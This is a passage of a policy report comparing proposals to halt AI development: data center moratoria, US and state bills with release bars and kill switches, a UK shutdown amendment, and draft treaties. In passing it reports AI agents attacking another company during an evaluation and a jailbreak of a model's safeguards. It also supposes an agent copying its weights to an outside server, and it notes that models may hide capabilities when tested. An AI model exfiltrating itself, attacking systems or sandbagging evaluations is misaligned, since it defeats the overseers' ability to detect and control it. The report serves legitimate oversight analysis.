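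Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Post that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would harm American competitiveness. Existing services could continue, but if demand for AI grew and nobody could add capacity, prices would rise or companies would limit use. Builders and their customers would also have to unwind large contracts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that companies signed slightly under $1 trillion of binding data center leases between January and October 2026.

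The sponsors emphasize the dangers of going ahead without rules. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor quotes Sanders as fearing that Congress is "totally unprepared" for the changes under way. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who sponsors the House version, said AI had caused more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025. Sanders also warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. These are reasons to regulate AI, but they don't address the objection about competitiveness.

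The export clause is the sponsors' best answer to that objection because it would give foreign governments a reason to pass similar laws. The bill's findings note that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if other countries did the same. The clause would work better on countries that rely on American chips than on China, the competitor that most worries the White House.

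Another dispute is over electricity. In March, technology executives pledged at the White House to protect households from higher bills caused by data centers. Noor reports that critics called the pledge unenforceable. Even if the companies kept it, they would satisfy only one of the bill's conditions.

S. 4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The House version is H.R. 9442, according to *Congress*, an appeal by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for the bill. In March, The Washington Post described the legislation as "all but certain to fail", and neither chamber has passed it. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

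The bill's supporters may have more influence in the next Congress, after Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Outside the Capitol on November 17, Representatives Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which many bills reach the floor. Food & Water Watch also lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as a supporter of a national halt.

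### State moratoria

States and towns have gone much further than Congress. On June 4, New York's legislature approved a one-year halt on permits for large new data centers, as part of a wider bill that also aimed to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Rather than wait for the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14 that imposed her own one-year pause, the first in any state according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*.

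The order temporarily stops state officials from issuing environmental permits for "hyperscale" projects, the largest data centers (Law360, *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*). It restricts developers less than the legislature's bill would (Post-Journal, *Hochul to sign less restrictive data center delay*, 2026). On December 2 the bill had not yet reached Hochul, and Dalban (2026) reported that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it (*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

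Texas matters more to the industry, because SemiAnalysis expects it to account for almost 30% of the data center capacity that the US adds in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, acted in two steps:

1. On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's power grid and halted approvals until it was finished, according to Cobler and Martinez (2026), in *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*.
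2. On September 21 he extended the halt to environmental permits, as Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, reported. This also held up developers who planned to generate their own power on site.

Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency told the Texas Tribune that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The grid operator aimed to file its audit by December 10, but Barkin and colleagues point out that filing it would not by itself restart approvals.

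Oregon first froze data center development on state land, then on October 9 extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027. In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation in early December, while environmental justice advocates argued for a moratorium on construction (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

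### Local bans and ballot measures

*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported that local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria from 2023 through June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026. By October 7, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a ban or moratorium, according to *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026). The two counts may use different methods, so they show only roughly how fast the number grew. Some places have renewed their pauses. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027.

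Voters have favored limits even more consistently than councils have. On November 3, they did so in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of some developments. Limits also won in all six of the year's earlier measures, and three more measures were due for a vote in December.

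| Result on November 3 | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved other limits or a statement of opposition | 7 |
| Defeated a measure that favored data centers | 13 |
| Defeated a proposed limit | 1 |

Only three of these measures were temporary moratoria, all in Maine. The 17 bans have no time limit. Some set a power threshold close to the one in S. 4214. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

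These votes have had little effect on construction so far. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that SemiAnalysis had examined about 21 gigawatts of projects in areas with local moratoria and found that only three, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Those three projects account for about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Most of the others were exempt or did not need the affected permit until after the moratorium ended. Developers turned away by one town can also try another, which they could not do under a national halt.

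The estimate leaves out the Texas freeze, which Barkin and colleagues consider the biggest risk to their forecast. In mid-November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of global spending on AI chips in 2030, partly because of delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Moratoria are not the only possible cause of such delays, since builders also face shortages of labor, equipment and money.

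### Power and water, or fear of AI

Most state and local moratoria have little to do with the danger of superintelligence. When Hochul signed her order, she said progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). As part of Abbott's audit, developers are asked how much energy and water their projects will use (Texas Public Radio, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*).

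Voters gave similar reasons. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also cites concerns about local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. The last concern is closest to a worry about AI itself, but people can object to the speed of construction without fearing the models.

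S. 4214 is unusual because it combines local objections to data centers with concerns about AI safety. A company could satisfy many local critics by paying for its own power plant, using less water and building farther from homes. These changes would not meet the bill's requirement for federal safety reviews, and they could speed up AI development by removing opposition to new sites. Barkin and colleagues are relatively unconcerned about candidates who want only such conditions, because developers can pay to meet them and keep building.

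The two groups can still support the same bill. Someone worried about electricity prices and someone worried about extinction both gain from a halt to construction, at least until a company offers cheap, clean power. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban therefore can't count the ballot results as votes for their cause. Voters in Defiance, for example, did not vote on whether a company should be allowed to train a more powerful model in another town.

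## Laws that would pause AI only under set conditions

A halt on construction slows careful and careless developers alike. Many lawmakers prefer conditional pauses, and the table lists the main proposals. None of these conditional pauses is in force. New York's bill became law, but only after the provision that could stop a release was removed.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Until |
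|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (2025) | Developer stays out of federal testing | Energy Department | Release | The developer takes part |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | None needed, since every advanced model requires approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | The regulator approves |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Model seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Release | The Secretary lifts the block |
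| FRONTIER Act, July version (2026) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Development or release | The department lifts the suspension |
| Lieu-Moran bill (2026) | Emergency, such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | The model's operation | The department lifts the order |
| UK "kill switch" amendment | AI security or operational emergency | Secretary of State | Whole data centers | The minister lifts the direction |
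| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court | Release and most use | The risk is no longer unreasonable |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court | Release and most use | The risk is no longer unreasonable |

Where an official orders the halt, the last column assumes that it has no fixed end date.

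A developer could normally challenge a federal order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. The British equivalent is judicial review. The federal order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended it. Under the two state bills, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge before anyone could force a halt, so the developer could argue its case first.

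### Approval before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program for models above the bill's compute threshold. Testers would attack each model with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) like those a sophisticated adversary would use, and some tests would be classified. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks. On request, the developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights.

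Under the bill, a developer that did not cooperate with testing could not release its model, and anyone who broke this rule would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after a terrible report. It could also use an untested model internally, because the bill counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access.

The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. The plan would cover licensing, hardware monitoring and any new agency or funding, and the Secretary would update it every year. The department would also have to propose options for government control, potentially including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 would therefore mainly gather evidence for a later law, which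 the government would need in order to stop a dangerous but cooperative developer.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the stricter MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to his news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as creating a full licensing regime, in which independent organizations would check advanced models and a regulator would have to approve each one before release.

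An overworked regulator delays a release under a licensing rule but lets it through under other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized an OpenAI plan on this point. The plan would require federal evaluators to test models before release but would not let them block one, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the strength of such a check is limited by the evaluators' capacity.

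Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but in August five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable decisions and opaque standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). A statute could give developers written criteria and give courts a standard for reviewing refusals.

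### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the text of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft that they have not yet formally introduced in Congress. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release and before internal use, which S. 2938 does not cover. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and due process for companies, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office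 of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is the most obvious input. The industry has been doubling the size of its largest training runs about twice a year. If a company were limited to one doubling a year, its largest run would grow to 4 times its original size after two years, instead of about 16 times.

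A limit on compute would not cover progress from better algorithms. A limit on capabilities would cover progress from any source, but a company would have to weaken or shelve a finished model that had improved too much. It would also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable in tests.

The quoted wording appears to let the company specify the limit, so the proposal's effect depends heavily on whether CAISI could reject a generous one. A limit of zero would be a pause. Developers would probably challenge that in court, citing *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A court might find that a power to slow growth doesn't clearly include the power to stop it.

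CAISI could also set a required level of "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated research. ControlAI's UK draft would write a similar ban into criminal law. SAFE would leave the decision to a regulator, who could adjust the rule as research methods changed but could also decide never to impose one.

The act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would use eight times as much compute by then.

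### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, began with the Great American AI Act, a long discussion draft, in June 2026. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

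Under this version, large developers would follow their own published safety frameworks, and private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department would check that they did. The department could suspend a model's development or deployment only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considered the bill unusually promising. The text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. "Impending" could mean tomorrow or next year, so officials could justify either acting early or waiting.

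The July bill counts compute sensibly. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a company couldn't stay under it by training a smaller model and then using a lot more compute to improve it.

Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined her. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would still let the government block dangerous models. They find it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer with lax safety rules of its own could comply with the bill until the danger was serious enough for the government to block its model.

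The revision also treats state laws differently. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and also overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. As of December, Trahan's revision, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in force, so a state could still adopt a stricter trigger if Congress chose a weak one.

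### Emergency stops

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published an early design, a model bill that would have created a federal agency to regulate frontier AI and monitor the hardware behind it. The group's announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *RTFB*, also lists emergency powers for the agency "to address imminent AI threats". Giving the regulator emergency powers makes sense because officials who already supervise a developer will understand its systems better in a crisis than newcomers would. It also gives one agency a great deal of power over an industry, which makes prompt court review more important.

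The US government has already taken a model offline without such a law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

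Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Roll Call, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Companies would also need a working kill switch before any emergency, or pay up to $2 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, so the conditions for a shutdown order would not be fully set until the agency had written its rules.

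In the UK, Alex Sobel's amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the Secretary of State a last-resort power to order data centers to shut down during AI emergencies. ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the amendment, says it has more than 10 supporters from several parties. Sobel argued that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

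A big advantage of shutting down a data center is that the operator does not have to understand the model or get the developer's cooperation. But one data center may serve thousands of unrelated customers, possibly including hospitals and banks, which would also lose service, so a minister would hesitate to order a shutdown on weak evidence. The order would also have no effect on a model running in Virginia for British users, or on an agent that had already copied itself abroad. The power is most useful against a dangerous system that is still confined to known buildings in Britain.

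### Bars on dangerous releases in California and New York

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers judge the danger of their own models. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely and have a written protocol for when to do so. After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

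If there was an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce this. If a violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that compute cost $500 million, the first fine could be up to $50 million.

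The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state lawmakers shifted from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act partly followed this trend by requiring large developers to publish safety protocols. But the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred them from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

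Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final law still requires companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it no longer forbids them to release a model when the remaining risk is unreasonable. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

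California had already passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in place of SB 1047. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Florida is instead seeking a conditional halt in court. It has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

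### One incident under two laws

Suppose an agent in training copies its model's weights to a server outside the company on day 1. Staff take until day 12 to discover this, about as long as OpenAI took to notice its agents' attack in July. The company had planned to release the model on day 20.

This would be a reportable incident under both the July FRONTIER Act and the original RAISE Act. A summary of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists the theft or escape of model weights among its "critical safety incidents". The FRONTIER deadlines in the table are from the June draft that the bill grew out of, as given in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and the table counts them from discovery. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days otherwise.

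| Day | FRONTIER Act, July version | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The weights leave, and nobody knows | The same |
| 12 | Staff discover the copy, and the reporting clock starts | The clock starts, and release becomes illegal if the risk is unreasonable |
| 13 | Report due if lives are at imminent risk, and the Commerce Department could suspend the model | No further duty yet |
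| 15 | No further duty yet | Report due to state officials, and the attorney general could ask a judge to block the release |
| 20 | Release goes ahead, unless the department has heard and acted | Release goes ahead only if the company thinks the risk reasonable and no judge has stopped it |
| 27 | Report due if lives were not at imminent risk | |

Under FRONTIER, the earliest likely halt is on day 13, and it could cover training as well as release. A halt that early would require the company to report an imminent danger to life and the department to act the same day. A company that thought the copy was harmless could wait until day 27, a week after the release, to report it, though an employee or a journalist could tell the government sooner.

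RAISE would have applied sooner but more narrowly. From day 12, the company would have had to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, without waiting for an order. If the company disagreed about the risk, the attorney general would have had five days between the report and the release to convince a judge. The law would never have stopped training, so the agent that escaped could have kept learning throughout.

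MONITOR would reduce the pressure on day 20 because the company couldn't release the model without approval. But none of the reporting deadlines in these bills would make up for the 11 days before anybody noticed the copy.

### Whether a trigger would work in time

Conditional laws would disrupt AI development far less than a general halt, because most research would continue and the restrictions would fall on models that have shown some sign of danger. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, praised it for covering only a "handful of companies", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Regulators would also learn from each test, whereas a ban on superintelligence requires lawmakers to define it before anyone has built it.

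Supporters also say such laws are easier to pass. SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and the July FRONTIER Act had several. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's law fits this pattern because its bar on release was dropped. It is good evidence that reporting duties can pass, but not that a power to order a halt can.

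The main objection is that officials will see the danger too late. OpenAI's agents attacked another company before OpenAI knew, and a model that can recognize a test may hide what it can do. The legal definitions add further delays. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares California's and New York's laws with the June federal draft, points out that some kinds of incident count under the state laws only if someone has already been harmed. The July FRONTIER Act would count a model's deception of its developer only outside a designed evaluation, with good reason, because testers provoke deception on purpose. But the Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation, so a company's lawyers could dispute whether a similar incident counts while the deadline passed.

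Agencies can also take years to define such terms. In 2022, Congress ordered companies to report major cyberattacks. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology found that a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

Closer monitoring is the best reply. SAFE's embedded evaluators could see warning signs without waiting for a company's report. The separate Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems do by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of work done without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would help detect a gradual change that produces no single alarming incident, but it would not require anyone to act on the figures.

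Critics also doubt that officials would use a halting power. Stopping a popular model has immediate and visible downsides, while the disaster it prevents may never have happened. Yet the Trump administration, which generally prefers self-regulation, imposed the June export controls after one report of a safeguard failure. This counterexample is limited because officials were responding to a specific technique that somebody could demonstrate, and they relented within weeks. Evidence that a model might someday escape control would be much easier to dispute.

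A badly written condition could make a halt harder. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. Courts tend to take a detailed statute as the limit of what an agency may do. An administration that can now improvise with export controls might, under such a law, have to prove an "imminent catastrophic risk" first. Anthropic promised a revision after an angry response from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

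How much these objections matter depends on how quickly dangerous abilities appear. Suppose evaluators test a model every three months and stop work when it comes within a set margin of a dangerous level. The margin has to be larger than the progress a developer can make in three months. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic, the evaluators must double the margin or test twice as often. If AI-run research produced a sudden jump in ability, the model could pass the dangerous level before the next test.

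Among these bills, only SAFE's limit on growth addresses this problem directly, because it would keep the change between tests small enough for evaluators to notice. The limit would need to take effect before such a jump, and under the current draft it would probably do so 18 months after the act became law.

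## Proposed treaties to halt superintelligence

Most advocates of a ban want a treaty because national laws, conditional or not, don't bind developers in other countries. A country that halted frontier training alone would lose time while developers elsewhere continued, and some of its researchers might move abroad to join them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the US and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

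Some national bills try to bring about an international treaty. The Sanders-Casar bill would require the department it creates to work with the State Department toward international agreements that ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call. But the president leads treaty negotiations, so a reluctant president could satisfy this clause with little effort. S. 4214's ban on chip exports would put pressure on other governments. Members of the House of Lords have also debated an international moratorium.

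### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with comments comparing each one to earlier arms control treaties. They call its numbers best guesses. Every party would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

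An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would run the monitoring. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties. This would allow quick updates, but it gives countries such as India and France a good reason to demand a seat on the council before joining. The draft allows for more members.

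The draft sets these limits on training:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, if it dated from before the agreement.
- Any run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to give the technical body access to all the training code and data, and could use only approved techniques.
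- Smaller runs would need no approval.

The ban would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers the Sanders-Casar pause. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, was trained with about three times as much compute as the draft permits. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits compute instead. They set the threshold low to leave a margin for better algorithms. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

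These limits would be hard to enforce if inspectors did not know where the chips were, so each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were, under continuous monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.

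Inspectors would watch the declared chips with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the reported jobs to check the reports. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a company with slow ones could still serve customers but could not train a large model. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

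The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with the compute they were allowed. The restrictions cover new ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which only to monitor. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research, but work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

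To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think that is practical because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. In the US, the restrictions on publishing and teaching would face the same First Amendment problem under a treaty as under a domestic ban, because American courts put constitutional rights above treaties.

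### Inspections, violations and states that stay out

A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the US and China could each block a search of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the proposal is modeled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own Executive Council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would remove the veto, because neither country could stop a search alone on a two-member council.

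Without that change, the US and China would depend largely on spying on each other. The draft allows this, and both governments would run their own verification with satellites and intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If one party accused another of a violation, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions" against a country or group trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centers. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and the other parties would agree not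 to retaliate. The council would review each attack afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could veto a finding against itself.

The same measures could apply to countries that never joined. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, which gives countries a reason to join. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

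Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for attacking data centers. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but an attack on a data center in China, Russia or the US could start a nuclear war, so the threat of attack would be credible mainly against weaker countries. The legality of such attacks is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, which many international lawyers think applies only once an armed attack has begun or is about to begin.

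### A university cluster and a frontier lab

Suppose a university has 32 H100 chips, worth about $1 million at 2025 prices, and a frontier lab has 100,000. The table uses the paper's assumption that chips run at half their peak speed for the fast 8-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

| Time to reach | University, 32 chips | Frontier lab, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations, where approval begins | 3.7 days | 1.7 minutes |
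| 10²³ operations, the limit for retraining older models | 37 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations, the limit for new models | 1 year | 2.8 hours |

The university's cluster has more than 16 chips, so the government would have to declare it, and the university might have to move it. Students could still train a small model over a long weekend without permission. A run that used the whole cluster for a week would take about 1.9×10²² operations and would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, even if the university were in Brazil. Few runs would be large enough to be banned outright. The research rules could matter more, because a student with an idea for a much better way to train general-purpose models might be unable to test it legally on any computer, however small.

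The training limits would stop the frontier lab from developing new flagship models. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take this lab about 12 days, would be a hundred times the limit. The lab could keep selling its existing models under inspection, but could make only small changes to them. Those sales might support the business for a while, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. The lab's research staff would have to move to narrower projects or leave.

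### How the draft has aged

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing companies' and governments' secrets to inspectors, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the agreement would. They also acknowledge that small research groups would be hard to detect, and that chips with secure built-in monitoring, which would reduce the need for on-site inspectors, could take another two to five years to develop.

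A bigger problem is that the draft controls training tightly but does much less to restrict how people use existing models. That made sense in August 2025, when the draft judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that by late 2026, AI was already speeding up AI research. Under the draft, a lab could keep its existing models running, and a government could secretly use them to look for better training methods.

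The paper had already warned that controls on inference would need "more invasive measures". Inspectors would have to know what existing models were working on, as well as check that nobody was training a new one. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but inspectors would find it harder to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming. Anyone who adopted the draft treaty now would have to add a system for monitoring how models are used or stop some existing models from running.

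### Three other proposals

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass their own laws, including license requirements for powerful models and bans on AI that improves AI or can escape its developers' control. A treaty would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undoing those laws. ControlAI's later UK bill is a step in this plan.

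The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops. The treaty would let developers continue above a compute threshold as long as government AI safety institutes audited their work, but the institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. PauseAI, a campaign group that organizes protests in many countries, wants an immediate halt to training general-purpose models more powerful than roughly GPT-4, supervised by an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

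| | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The treaty takes effect | National bans take effect, followed by a treaty | Safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | The treaty takes effect |
| Duration | No fixed end, possibly decades | 20 years | Until the risk is acceptable | Until developers can build such models safely and under democratic control |
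| Verification | Chip declarations, inspectors on site and spying | National licensing, then international oversight | Audits by a network of safety institutes | Approval by an international agency, and tracking of chip sales |
| First signatories | The US and China | Countries that have passed their own limits | At least the US and China | As many countries as possible, with the US urged to act at once |

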